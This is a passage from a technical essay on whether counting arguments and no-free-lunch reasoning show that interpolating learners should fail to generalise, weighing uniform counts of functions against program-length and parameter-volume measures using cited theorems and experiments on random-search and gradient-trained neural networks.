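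The gap between the two measures grows with the number of inputs. Suppose there are 1,000 unseen inputs, two labels and a target that gives every input the same label. Under the uniform count, about one hypothesis in seven billion reaches 60% accuracy. Under the other measure, the hypotheses that reach it have 401/1,001 of the weight, or about 40%, and this share hardly falls as inputs are added. The second measure is also symmetric between the two labels, and its average accuracy is still one half, but it lacks independence, since ρ is 1/3 for this target. For a target that gives each label to half of the unseen inputs, the correlations cancel, and nearly all hypotheses score close to chance under both measures. So a person who is "indifferent" can accept or reject the claim about a constant target, depending on what they are indifferent to.

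The philosopher Michael Huemer, whom Belrose and Pope quote, proposed a restriction that would remove some of this freedom. If one variable explains another, indifference may apply to the first, and we must derive the probabilities of the second from it. With the chord, we would ask what physical process drew it. With a learner, the program and its settings explain which hypothesis comes out, not the reverse. Huemer's rule therefore forbids a uniform count over hypotheses. It also forbids a uniform count over the lists that pair training sets with hypotheses, which is how the uniform count over algorithms worked.

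Belrose and Pope reject even the restricted principle, but it is still an improvement because it draws attention to how learners come about. It does not settle which measure to use, since the more basic variable could be a program's source code, the circuits that run it or the habits of the person who wrote it.

### Would almost any measure agree?

Defenders of counting arguments have a reply to Bertrand's paradox. In the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, one of them grants that a count always needs a measure, but argues that every measure that seems reasonable gives the same verdict. Others go further. They argue that some definite process generates the outcome, and that although we don't know which, almost any process would make the good outcome rare unless somebody had built very specific information into it. Critics answer that this is a counting argument about counting arguments,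 and open to the same objections. The dispute was about the goals of AI systems, but these arguments apply equally well to measures on learning algorithms.

The critics have the stronger argument, and it can be made exact. To say that almost any measure gives a certain result, we need weights on measures. Drawing a measure according to those weights and then an algorithm from that measure is equivalent to drawing an algorithm once from an averaged measure. If failure is nearly certain under the averaged measure, it is nearly certain under almost all the individual measures, and vice versa. Counting measures therefore leads to the same conclusion as an ordinary count of algorithms under the averaged measure. If the weights favour no hypothesis over any other, the averaged measure is the uniform count.

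One version of the defenders' reply has some merit, and it needs no weights on measures. Each algorithm beats chance by a margin ε on at most a share exp(−2ε²N) of the targets that fit the training data, and averaging over algorithms, with any weights, cannot raise that share. So for any measure on algorithms fixed in advance, almost all algorithms fail on almost all targets. But "almost all targets" here is a uniform count, and the claim at issue is about targets like addition and the other things people want a machine to learn, which could all be among the exceptions.

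The remark about "very specific information" is partly right. At most 1/w functions can have a weight of w or more, so any measure must give very little weight to nearly all of the possible addition tables. But a measure can favour addition without containing any information about it. Suppose that a program of 50 bytes, or 400 bits, can add. A measure that gives each program a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits then gives addition at least 2⁻⁴⁰⁰, or about 10⁻¹²⁰. The uniform count gives it a weight with about 430 million zeros after the decimal point. The difference comes from a general preference for short programs, which would give the same minimum weight to any other rule that fits in 50 bytes.

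The claim may still be true, but the critics' objection means that we can't establish it without examining particular measures and the reasons for them.

### Weighting by program length

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A short-program measure gives more weight to objects with low complexity. The best-known example, due to Ray Solomonoff, assigns each object the probability that a universal computer (one that can run any program) will output it when the program is a string of coin tosses.

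This measure is itself a kind of count. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay points out that a short specification leaves the remaining bits free. For any 400-bit program, 2⁶⁰⁰ of the 1,000-bit programs begin with it, and they all do the same thing if the computer ignores the rest. Giving every program of a fixed length equal weight therefore gives much more weight to functions that short programs can compute. If code is the more basic variable, Huemer's restriction favours this measure.

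Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter used the measure as a distribution over targets in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*. They first proved that there is a free lunch, meaning that some algorithm has an expected error below one half when it sees the labels of all but a fixed number of inputs and the total number of inputs is large enough. The proof uses an algorithm that predicts 1 whenever every training label is 1. This algorithm beats chance because the function that always outputs 1 keeps a fixed share of the weight as the number of inputs grows. They call the result "extremely weak", and it is, because it doesn't show that the advantage over coin-tossing is useful.

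Lattimore and Hutter get a much stronger result for an algorithm that returns the simplest function that fits the training data. If a suitably random procedure selects a small share θ of the n inputs for training, the algorithm's error is at most roughly 2K/(θn), where K is the complexity of the target in bits. For a target of 500 bits, a million inputs and a training share of 5%, this bound is about 2%, and the constants in the full bound could add about two percentage points. The random selection matters, as Lattimore and Hutter show with an example of 16 inputs, the four-digit binary strings from 0000 to 1111, where the correct label is the first digit. If the first eight are used for training, every training label is 0. The simplest fitting function is then probably "always 0", which is wrong on all of the other eight.

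Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, tested whether the targets people care about are simple in this sense by using trained networks to compress labels. The better a network predicts the labels, the fewer bits are needed to record them. For most of the data tables they tried, the total, including the compressed network and its code, was well below the number of bits needed to store the labels directly. Networks also greatly compressed the labels of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs. At most a fraction 2¹⁻ᵇ of all label strings of a given length can be shortened by b bits, so a saving of even 1,000 bits is overwhelming evidence against uniformly random labels.

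Ebtekar and colleagues accept these findings but ask what the complexity is measured relative to, and why. They add that an argument from past success assumes the next problem will resemble the earlier ones. Compressible labels matter to the claim about algorithms only if the measure on algorithms also favours simplicity.

Brevity does help if we apply it to hypotheses. Goldblum and colleagues use a guarantee for hypotheses of a given length. If K is the length of a hypothesis in bits and m the number of independent training examples, then with probability 1 − δ

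error on new data ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)

for all hypotheses at once. A 500-bit hypothesis that fits 10,000 examples perfectly has an error of at most about 13%, with 99% confidence. No assumption about the target is involved beyond the fact that such a short hypothesis fits its labels.

Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, argue that the mathematics does not support the conclusion that simple rules are more likely to be true. The guarantee works because there are few short descriptions, and it would work for any other equally small set of hypotheses that contained one that fits. They cite the computer scientist Judea Pearl's 1978 remark that "no logical argument can possibly connect simplicity with credibility". They instead defend a practical advantage of simplicity. Lengths start at zero, so a learner with no information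 about the target can begin with the shortest hypotheses and allow longer ones until something fits.

### Short for whom?

The length of a program depends on the programming language. For long programs the choice matters little, because translating from one language to another adds at most a fixed length. That added length can still be decisive in a small problem, and Ebtekar and colleagues admit that "simplicity" can become a name for any preference, because for any distribution there is a code that gives the most probable items the shortest descriptions.

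They propose to replace simplicity with accessibility. The shorter the string needed to retrieve a piece of information, given everything one already has, the more accessible that information is. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but a reader who knows where to find a copy needs only the title. They call all the information at hand a vantage point, and model it as a universal computer that can consult a store of data, q. A prediction method that somebody can download with one command is accessible, whereas one with next year's sports results written into it is not.

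Their main theorem compares two predictors on a sequence of data x. One is the mixture Mq, which combines the predictions of all programs and gives more weight to those that are short from the vantage point. The other is any rival program p. The score is log loss, which charges a predictor −log₂ of the probability it gave to what actually happened. Up to a constant,

loss(Mq, x) − loss(p, x) ≤ information about x that is in p but not in q.

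A rival can therefore beat the mixture by a wide margin only if its code already contains part of the answer. A companion theorem shows that no short procedure can reliably create such code from what is in q, even using random numbers. Suppose a 400-bit program, run from the vantage point, generates a million labels in order. The mixture's total loss is then at most about 400 bits plus the constant. The mixture loses more than one bit each time it puts less than half its probability on the correct label, so this happens at most a few hundred times in a million predictions.

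This theorem is strong, but it guarantees only that no accessible rival would predict much better than the mixture, not that the mixture will predict well. It also depends on log loss. If we count mistakes instead, the mixture's best guess is wrong every time on some contrived sequences, while either "always 0" or "always 1" is right at least half the time. No computer can carry out the mixture exactly.

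Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that everyone agree on one basic computer as the reference machine and put their preferred languages into q. This makes the choice of computer fairly unimportant, but it moves the dependence into q, which differs from person to person. That is acceptable for someone choosing a predictor, since nobody can use information they don't have. It is less satisfactory for describing a typical learning algorithm, because "typical" will then mean something different for a programmer in 1960 and a programmer today.

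### A lookup table with a default answer

The results so far don't settle whether a short-program measure refutes the claim, because they weight targets, hypotheses or predictors of sequences, and μ has to weight learning algorithms. We can define such a μ by giving each interpolating learning algorithm a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length of its program, and scaling the weights to add up to one.

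The strict form of the claim is now false. A counterexample is an algorithm that returns addition if addition fits the training data, and otherwise memorises the data. Its program does not get longer as the range of numbers increases, so its weight does not shrink, and the total weight of successful algorithms cannot tend to zero. Changing the reference machine multiplies the algorithm's weight by some factor but never makes it zero. The same reasoning applies to any target that a single program can learn however many inputs there are.

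That result is weak, since the weight might stay at 2⁻⁵⁰⁰. To know whether *most* of the weight goes to algorithms that generalise, we have to look at which interpolating learners have the shortest programs. A strong candidate stores the training examples, returns the stored label for any input among them, and returns 0 for everything else. This takes a line or two in most programming languages and fits every consistent training set perfectly. On four-digit addition, it gets at most one unseen problem right, 0 + 0. Changing the default to 9,999, the most common sum, raises its accuracy to about one in 10,000.

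The lookup table shows how weighting algorithms by brevity differs from weighting hypotheses by brevity. The hypothesis that the table returns is long, because describing it means specifying which 992 problems get a proper answer. If those problems were picked at random, this takes about 18,000 bits, compared with our 400 for addition, so a measure that weights hypotheses by brevity gives addition more weight by an enormous factor. But the *algorithm* that returns the table is short, because it receives the examples as input and need not contain them. A measure that weights algorithms by brevity may well give the lookup table more weight than a program that trains a neural network, which needs far more code on a bare machine.

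Belrose and Pope give a parody argument that deliberately ignores this distinction. The argument is that a network that overfits can compute something very simple outside its training set, such as a constant, so overfitting is simpler than generalising and training will favour it. This is wrong about hypotheses once there are more than a handful of examples, because the list of exceptions to the constant becomes longer than the rule that would explain them. For a 400-bit rule, this happens after about ten examples. The parody does have some merit as a claim about the length of learning algorithms.

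Short-program measures also lack the symmetry and independence that made the claim true under a uniform count. A program that runs a good learner and then reverses its answers on new inputs is slightly longer than the learner, so it gets less weight and the symmetry fails. Both programs apply one rule to all new inputs, so their answers on different inputs are not independent. But the lookup table's default answer could as easily be 1 as 0, and favouring short programs gives us no reason to expect the better one.

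The total weight of the successful algorithms depends on the machine used to measure program length. On a bare machine, the table and algorithms like it probably get most of the weight. On a present-day computer with the usual software installed, a command that trains a working classifier is about as short as the table, so the balance could be quite different. But that software contains methods that people kept because they worked, and stored data that already includes the rule for addition would violate the condition that nobody may look at the target when choosing μ. The theorems about short programs guarantee only that the successful algorithms get more than zero weight when some fixed program can learn the target.

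## Counting parameter settings instead of functions

Each setting of a neural network's parameters determines a function, so we can count parameter settings as well as functions and programs. Counting settings gives a very different answer from counting functions, because some functions come from vastly more settings than others.

### A network small enough to count

In a tiny network for the lamp, each of the three switches has a weight of −1, 0 or 1. The network adds the weights of the switches that are on, and predicts that the lamp lights if the sum exceeds a threshold, which is also −1, 0 or 1. That makes 3⁴ = 81 parameter settings, compared with 256 possible functions of three switches.

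Of the 81 parameter settings, 28 produce the function "always off" and 8 produce "always on". One produces "at least two" (all weights 1, threshold 1), and none produces "an odd number". So "always off" gets about 35% of the weight if all parameter settings are weighted equally, but 0.4% if all functions are.

Fourteen of the parameter settings fit the two training labels. If the true rule is "at least two", they get 61% of the six untried switch positions right on average, compared with 50% for the 64 fitting functions. If the true rule is "an odd number", which has the opposite label at each of those positions, they get 39%. The no-free-lunch theorem still holds, since the average over all 64 possible wirings is 50%. But counting parameter settings lacks the symmetry between labels that counting functions equally has, so the average is no longer 50% for every target.

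*Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) uses "parameter-function map" for the rule that takes each parameter setting to the function it produces. A function's parameter volume is the share of settings, under a stated distribution, that produce it. We have to state the distribution because real networks have continuous parameters. Researchers usually draw each parameter from a bell curve or uniformly from a bounded range.

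There are two reasons to take this measure seriously. First, parameters determine the function, so Huemer's restriction on the principle of indifference favours counting parameters over counting functions. Second, people draw a network's initial parameters from such a distribution before they train it. Whether gradient descent then reaches functions in proportion to their volume is a separate question, discussed in the next section.

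A parameter distribution also yields a measure μ on learning algorithms. A procedure called guess and check draws parameter settings at random from this distribution until one fits the training data. If we fix the sequence of draws in advance, the procedure becomes a deterministic interpolating algorithm, and each sequence gives a different one. Drawing the sequence at random therefore draws an algorithm from μ, which nobody has fitted to the target. The share of these algorithms that fail on a given training set equals the share of the interpolating parameter volume that fails. If that share is small for the targets people care about, the claim is false under μ.

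### Ten billion random networks

Valle Pérez and colleagues measured parameter volumes in a network with seven on/off inputs, one on/off output, and two layers of 40 neurons between them. (A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes on the result.) The seven inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. They checked that the network could express almost all of these functions. Then, without training the network, they drew its parameters at random up to ten billion times and counted how often each function appeared.

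Some functions came up many times in the ten billion draws, which would almost certainly not have happened if all functions were equally likely. When the researchers ranked the functions by frequency, the function at rank r had a probability of about 1/(88.7r), where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of 2¹²⁸. By this formula, the most common function takes up about 1.1% of the parameter volume. If the formula holds for the whole ranking, probabilities range over 39 orders of magnitude, and about one function in 3 × 10¹⁹ takes up half of the volume. These last two figures are extrapolations, because ten billion draws are too few to measure the frequency of a function that turns up less than once in ten billion.

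Several bell curves and uniform ranges for the parameters gave nearly the same ranking curve, so the choice of distribution mattered less here than in Bertrand's chord problem.

Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote each function as a string of 128 outputs and measured its Lempel–Ziv complexity, which is low when the string is mostly repeated patterns. In 100 million draws, every function with a high probability had low complexity. Probability was also related to the length of the shortest logical formula for the function, so the result does not depend on one definition of simplicity.

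They explain this with a bound from algorithmic information theory. If the map from parameters to functions is itself simple, then the probability of a function f is at most

2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) approximates its Kolmogorov complexity and a and b depend on the map but not on f. The bound prevents complex functions from having a large volume. It doesn't prove that any function has a large volume, because a map that spread its volume evenly would satisfy it too, and the researchers acknowledge this. The evidence that the map is uneven comes from the sampling.

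A bias towards simple functions helps a network generalise only if the target is simple. When Valle Pérez and colleagues trained the seven-input network, its error on new inputs increased with the complexity of the target, and it did badly on random targets. Nearly all of the 2¹²⁸ possible functions are complex, so if each counts equally, the network would fail on almost all targets, as every algorithm must.

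### How bad settings drop out

Simplicity is one explanation for why interpolating networks generalise. But Martinetz and Martinetz (2023), in *Do Highly Over-Parameterized Neural Networks Generalize Since Bad Solutions Are Rare?*, derive a bound that depends only on volumes and errors.

Let the error of a parameter setting be the probability that it mislabels a random input, whether or not that input was in the training set. Let E₀ be the lowest error of any setting. Call a setting bad if its error is at least E₀ + b, and let g be the share of all settings with error below E₀ + b/2.

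A setting with error E labels one random example correctly with probability 1 − E, so it fits n independent examples with probability (1 − E)ⁿ. If we set the total volume to 1 and average over training sets, the volume of bad settings that fit is at most (1 − E₀ − b)ⁿ. The good settings have volume g, and each fits with a probability of at least (1 − E₀ − b/2)ⁿ. The average volume of all settings that fit is therefore at least g(1 − E₀ − b/2)ⁿ. Dividing gives

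mean bad interpolating volume / mean interpolating volume ≤ (1/g) · [(1 − E₀ − b)/(1 − E₀ − b/2)]ⁿ ≤ (1/g) exp(−bn/2).

The last step holds because the fraction in square brackets is at most 1 − b/2, which is at most exp(−b/2).

As examples accumulate, they rule out both good and bad settings, but they rule out the bad ones faster. The number of parameters does not appear in the formula, so a network with ten times as many parameters gets the same bound if the same share of its settings is good.

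The formula compares two means over training sets, but we want to know what share of the interpolating volume is bad for a typical training set. The ratio of the means can differ from that share. Suppose half of all training sets leave an interpolating volume of 100 units, of which 1 is bad, and the other half leave a volume of 1 unit, all of it bad. The mean bad volume is 1 and the mean total volume is 50.5, so the ratio of the means is about 2%. But the expected bad share is the mean of 1% and 100%, which is 50.5%.

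Martinetz and Martinetz show that the expected share is no larger than the ratio of means if and only if the bad share is not negatively correlated with the interpolating volume. In other words, the training sets that are hardest to fit must not also tend to have the largest share of bad fits. They argue that this is plausible, but they do not prove it for neural networks. In their experiments the correlation was usually about zero and never negative.

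If the condition holds and the bound is 1%, at most one training set in ten can leave an interpolating volume that is at least 10% bad, since otherwise the average would exceed 1%.

### One formula with two verdicts

Let b = 0.2, so that a bad setting mislabels at least 20 percentage points more inputs than the best one does. Suppose that only one parameter setting in a million comes within 10 points of the best. The bound falls below 1% when

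10⁶ · exp(−0.1n) < 0.01,

which requires n > 10 · ln(10⁸) ≈ 184.2, or 185 examples. Good settings can be very rare to begin with, because the required number of examples depends only on the logarithm of g. Making them ten times rarer adds about 23 examples.

Now apply the formula to a uniform count of functions on seven on/off inputs. We can treat this as a model with 128 on/off parameters, each of which is the label of one input. Some setting matches the target exactly, so E₀ = 0, and the good settings are those with an error below 10%, meaning at most 12 wrong labels out of 128. Their share is

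g = [C(128, 0) + C(128, 1) + … + C(128, 12)] / 2¹²⁸ ≈ 8 × 10⁻²³,

where C(128, j) is the number of ways to choose which j labels are wrong. The bound now falls below 1% only after about 555 draws, from a domain that has just 128 inputs. By then fewer than two inputs remain unseen on average. The learner has a low error because it has memorised nearly everything, and its accuracy on the remaining inputs is still one half.

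The correlation condition holds in this case. A training set with more distinct inputs leaves a smaller interpolating volume, and the functions in that volume have fewer unseen labels to get wrong, so the volume and the bad share fall together.

| What gets equal weight | g | Draws needed | Of 128 inputs, still unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions, for any target | 8 × 10⁻²³ | 555 | 2 |
| Parameters, if one setting in a million is good | 10⁻⁶ | 185 | 30 |
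| Parameters, if the target is the most common function in Valle Pérez and colleagues' ranking | at least 0.011 | at most 91 | 63 |

The gap widens as the domain grows. Under the uniform count, g shrinks exponentially with the number of inputs, and the bound always requires roughly 3.7 draws per input, enough to leave only about 2.5% of a large domain unseen. If we count parameters, g need not shrink as the domain grows. Networks that separate photographs of cats and dogs well at one resolution do not become rarer merely because more photographs exist.

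The same mathematics can therefore support or undermine the counting argument, depending on whether we count functions or parameter settings. The result depends on g, which measures how well the network's parameter-function map suits the target. If random networks almost never approximate the target, counting parameter settings gives little more reason to expect generalisation than counting functions does.

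Martinetz and Martinetz estimated the distribution of errors on several small problems by drawing network weights at random. One problem was to separate two overlapping clouds of points in ten dimensions, where the lowest possible error was 2.28%. Most random networks had an error near 50%, and good ones were rare. But among the random networks that fitted 30 training examples, more than three quarters had a test error below 20%. A network with 1,200 weights gave almost the same results as one with 120.

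They got similar results with handwritten digits. With 24 training examples of the digits 1 and 2, about three quarters of the random fits had an error below 20%, even in a network with 7,860 weights. They also tried VGG19, an image classifier with about 140 million weights, on photographs of aeroplanes and motorcycles. With ten training images per class, networks that fitted these by chance were about 75% accurate on other photographs. Finding a fit took several million draws for the larger training sets, so the experiments stopped there.

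A network with ten hidden layers did worse at first. Many of its parameter settings gave every input the same label, and these fit the data whenever a very small training set contained only one class. One example of the other class ruled them all out. These were easy two-class problems with few examples, but the random fits did far better than a uniform count over functions would predict.

### Why spare neurons favour simple functions

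Adding neurons to a network greatly increases the number of functions it can compute, but it need not make the good ones harder to find. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) show why in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*. A wide network can compute the same function as a narrow one with many different weight settings, because once its spare neurons are switched off, most of their weights can take any value.

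For example, take a network with 100 inputs, one layer of 1,000 neurons and a single output. Let each of its 101,000 weights be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. Suppose a narrow network with the same inputs and three neurons computes the target. The wide network computes the same function if three of its neurons copy those of the narrow one, which fixes 303 weights, and the other 997 neurons each have an outgoing weight of zero. This fixes 1,300 weights in all, and the other 99,700 can take any value because the neurons they feed into have no effect on the output.

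The target's parameter volume is therefore at least 3⁻¹³⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁶²⁰. A function that requires a specific value for every weight, apart from the order of the neurons, has a volume of only about 10⁻⁴⁵⁶⁰⁰, even though 1,000 neurons can be ordered in about 10²⁵⁷⁰ ways. The narrow target's volume is about 10⁴⁵⁰⁰⁰ times as large.

The number of examples that guess and check needs depends on the logarithm of the volume, so a volume of 10⁻⁶²⁰ is less of an obstacle than it may seem. Let p be the probability that a random network computes the target exactly. Guess and check needs at most 1/p draws on average, since a network that computes the target always fits the data. We can imagine making all the draws before seeing any data, so the procedure in effect selects from a class of about 1/p rules. The number of examples a finite class requires grows with the logarithm of its size, as in the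 earlier example with a million rules.

Buzaglo and colleagues prove a version of this for the bad share of the interpolating volume. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training set, the share of that volume with an error of r or more is below δ, provided the number of examples exceeds

[ln(1/p) + 6 ln(2/δ)] / r.

For the network above, with r = 10% and δ = 1%, this comes to about 14,600 examples. A bound based on the total number of parameter settings would require about 1.1 million. The theorem bounds the share directly, so it does not need the correlation condition, but it does assume that some setting of the network matches the target exactly.

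The bound increases with the size of the wide network, but much less than a plain parameter count would suggest. Doubling the number of neurons to 2,000 adds 101,000 weights and raises the requirement from 14,600 examples to about 25,600, because one more weight must be zero for each spare neuron.

The assumption about the target is also strong. If only a wide network can compute the target, p may be so small that the theorem guarantees nothing useful. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest a link with short programs, since small networks can encode small logic circuits, but leave open whether the parameter-function map favours all functions with short programs.

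### Fitting labels that are wrong

Real training data contain mistakes. An interpolating network has to reproduce them, which a narrow network that computes the true rule cannot do. In *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets*, Harel, Hoza and colleagues (2024) study how a randomly drawn interpolating network behaves on such data.

Suppose a narrow network determines the true labels, and noise then flips each label independently with probability ε. Harel and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, a random network that fits every training label has an expected error close to 2ε(1 − ε) on new examples with the same noise. If 10% of labels are flipped, the expected error is about 18%, compared with 10% for a network that always predicts the true label and 50% for random guessing.

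The formula gives the probability that a prediction disagrees with a noisy label, which happens when exactly one of them differs from the true rule. If each differs with probability ε, independently of the other, this probability is ε(1 − ε) + (1 − ε)ε. An error of 18% on noisy labels therefore corresponds to an error of 10% on the true ones. The network is wrong on new inputs about as often as the training labels were wrong, whereas under a uniform count over functions it would be wrong half the time.

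The proof constructs a network in which one part computes the true rule, another stores the flipped labels, and a final stage combines the two. To leading order, storing the flips takes nH(ε) weights for n examples, where H(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε). With 10,000 examples and 10% noise, that is about 4,700 weights. The spare neurons can again be switched off. Memorising exceptions uses up parameter volume, but the network can still compute the rule everywhere else.

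The guarantee is weaker if the noise depends on the input, limiting the expected error to about 28% when the noise level averages 10%. The theorem covers networks with on/off weights and at least 16 layers. It also requires layers so wide that, as Harel and colleagues admit, they might be considered impractical for real data sets. The guarantee is tight only if the total number of neurons is small compared with the number of examples.

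### Random search against gradient descent

These theorems make assumptions about the target, so random search also needs to be tested on real images. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), Chiang and colleagues tried guess and check on small image-recognition tasks and found that the resulting networks generalised about as well as those trained by gradient descent. They proposed the volume hypothesis, that among parameter settings that fit the data, those that generalise well occupy much more of the parameter space than those that generalise badly. On this view, good generalisation comes mostly from the architecture, and gradient descent adds little.

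Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated Chiang and colleagues' comparison of gradient descent with random search and found that the original starting weights had made gradient descent generalise worse. One of their tests used LeNet, a small image network, and 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7. For each method, they collected 2,000 networks that fitted all 16 images. With the original starting weights, drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, average test accuracy was 83.6% for gradient descent and 82.8% for random search. With the smaller starting weights that practitioners normally use, gradient descent reached 96.3%.

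The range of the weights affects gradient descent but not random search. Multiplying all the weights in one layer of a LeNet by the same positive number doesn't change the labels the network predicts, so random search does equally well at any scale. Gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to the remaining training error. Large weights produce very confident predictions, and once these are right on all 16 images, almost no error remains and training stalls early.

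Peleg and Hein conclude that the functions gradient descent finds occupy only a small part of the interpolating volume. This is a good objection to the idea that gradient descent adds little, but the counting argument still fails, because random parameters reached 82.8% without gradient descent, rather than the 50% expected under a uniform count over functions.

The effects of network size are less clear. Peleg and Hein found that additional width hardly changed the accuracy of random search and that additional depth reduced it. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky (2025) studied matrix factorisation, a simplified setting in which a product of matrices replaces a network's layers. They proved that guess and check generalises worse in this setting as width increases and better as depth increases. They believe the width result is the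 first proof that guess and check can be inferior to gradient descent. Increasing a network's size therefore does not always increase the share of parameter settings fitting the training data that also generalise well.

All the experiments with guess and check are limited in practice to small training sets. A random two-label function fits 16 examples once in 65,536 attempts and 32 examples about once in four billion. Random networks do somewhat better on structured data, but the number of attempts needed still grows exponentially with the number of examples, and Peleg and Hein never used more than 32.

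Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, got past this limit by estimating volumes without waiting for a random guess to succeed. Their networks had about 76,000 to 152,000 parameters, each set to −1 or 1. They trained the networks to sort images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing) into ten classes. With up to 600 training images, they estimated how many parameter settings gave each combination of training and test accuracy.

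Their method, the Wang–Landau algorithm, comes from statistical physics. It walks randomly through parameter settings, flipping a few weights at each step. It keeps a running estimate of the number of settings at each pair of accuracies and raises the estimate for a pair whenever the walk visits it. The algorithm always accepts moves towards pairs with low estimates and often rejects moves towards pairs with high ones, so the walk spends more time at pairs that few settings produce than it otherwise would. When the walk visits all pairs about equally often, the estimates are roughly proportional to the true counts. The algorithm then refines the estimates by repeating the process with smaller adjustments.

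The number of settings that fitted every training image peaked at one test accuracy and fell steeply on either side, so a network chosen at random from these settings would almost certainly have a test accuracy close to the peak value. Pakman and colleagues compared this value with the accuracy of gradient-based training, using 30, 300 and 600 training images. Across three architectures and both image collections, the advantage of gradient-based training generally shrank as the training set grew.

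This could explain why earlier experiments disagreed. Peleg and Hein used very small training sets, where gradient descent had a large advantage. Yang and colleagues (2026), whose work Pakman and colleagues describe, used much larger ones and a simulation technique from molecular physics. Yang and colleagues found that in many models, the volume of parameter settings that fit the training data exactly was largest at a test performance similar to or better than that of carefully tuned gradient descent. In one example, the effect disappeared when the network was wide enough.

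Ebtekar and colleagues cite both Chiang and colleagues and Pakman and colleagues as evidence that random search generalises well. Pakman and colleagues' finding is more qualified, since it concerns how the gap between random sampling and gradient descent changes with the amount of data. They had to restrict their estimates to a band of test accuracies ten percentage points wide, around a peak they had found in preliminary runs, so they could have missed a separate peak outside that band. Networks with continuous weights might also behave differently.

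They also have a conceptual objection. Whether a parameter setting generalises depends on the target as well as the training data, so whether good settings have a large volume depends on more than the network. They prefer to say that the parameter-function map favours simple functions, and that good settings therefore have a large volume when the target is simple. This seems right, and it explains why g in the earlier bound has to refer to a target.

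### The volume around a trained network

Language models are far too large for any of these searches. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) instead start from a trained network and estimate its local volume, the size of the region around it in which the network's behaviour hardly changes. For example, they use Pythia 31M, a small language model with 31 million parameters, and estimate the probability that random initial parameters would land in the region around the trained model where predictions differ from its own by at most 0.01 nats of KL divergence. KL divergence is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

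Such a probability is bound to be tiny, since random parameters do not produce a model of English. But this would not show that training should fail, for the same reason that 10⁻⁶²⁰ did not in the earlier example. The theorem of Buzaglo and colleagues implies that even if a classifier's target had a volume of only 10 to the power of minus one million, about 23 million independent examples would be enough. Nearly all the parameter settings that fit them, by volume, would have an error below 10%. The theorem does not apply directly to language models, whose training examples are not independent and whose targets are not fixed labels, but it shows why a small volume alone does not rule out good generalisation.

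Deciding between the counting argument and the volume hypothesis would require comparing the total volume of good settings with the total volume of bad settings that fit the training data equally well. A local volume covers only one region, so it understates how much of the parameter space produces a given behaviour. The same behaviour also occurs elsewhere, for example wherever the same neurons appear in a different order. This applies to overfitting networks too. Local volumes are therefore most informative when researchers compare a network that generalises with one that does not, using the same architecture and training data for both. Even then, the number of separate regions of each kind remains unknown.

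## What architecture, optimiser and regularisation each contribute

Guess and check is a research tool. In practice, people who train networks choose an architecture (how the neurons connect and what each one computes), a distribution for the initial weights, and an optimiser that adjusts the weights to reduce the training error. They often add explicit regularisation, an extra measure against overfitting. Any of these choices can contribute inductive bias.

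If generalisation depends on the architecture, the optimiser or the regularisation, then removing or reversing that choice should send accuracy on new inputs down towards chance, as the uniform count predicts. For a task with ten labels, chance is 10%. A drop from 95% to 92% matters a great deal to practitioners, but it leaves accuracy far above chance, so it does not show that generalisation depends on that choice.

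### Same optimiser, different architecture

In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019) used stochastic gradient descent to train two models on the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10. One was a neural network with 269,722 parameters. The other was a linear model with 298,369 parameters, which computed weighted sums of pixel intensities and of products of pairs of pixels. Both fitted the training photographs perfectly, but the network classified 92% of the test photographs correctly and the linear model only 49%, which is still nearly five times as good as chance. Since the models had the same optimiser and similar numbers of parameters, the 43-point difference came from the architecture.

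Outright failure occurs again only when more is removed. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) studied untrained networks. They drew random weights for many architectures and measured the complexity of the resulting functions, for example by how rapidly the output fluctuates as the input changes and how well a list of outputs compresses.

The activation function, which each neuron applies to the weighted sum of its inputs, mattered most. Virtually all random networks with the common ReLU activation, which keeps positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, computed simple functions, whatever the number of layers or the size of the weights. With tanh, which squeezes the sum into the range from −1 to 1, or with a sine wave, complexity rose steeply as layers were added or weights grew. Residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output) and layer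 normalisation (which rescales the signals in a layer) pushed networks towards simple functions, while multiplying signals together, as the attention layers of language models do, pushed them towards complex ones. Adding neurons to a layer did not affect complexity.

Teney and colleagues then built an architecture with no such preference. Its parameters set the strengths and offsets of sine waves, and random parameters give fast and slow waves equal weight, so the untrained network's output looks like white noise. Gradient descent can train this network like any other, but they found the network "practically useless". They also report that Chiang and colleagues' random search still succeeds when the training error is scored differently, but fails with this architecture. So gradient descent alone does not make an architecture useful if it treats all frequencies alike.

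Valle Pérez and colleagues found that networks biased towards simple functions do badly on complex targets. Teney and colleagues tested whether a different bias helps. The input was a list of whole numbers from 0 to 15, and the label depended on the remainder after dividing their sum by 10, 7 or 4. A smaller divisor makes the target more complex, because the label changes more often as the sum increases. ReLU networks generalised only with the divisor 10. With the smaller divisors they could still reach perfect training accuracy, but they failed on new inputs. Some networks with other activation functions solved all three versions after the researchers tuned a constant that made the networks' functions more complex. Others failed whatever the value of the constant, so matching the target's complexity helps but isn't enough.

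### How strong a preference is strong enough?

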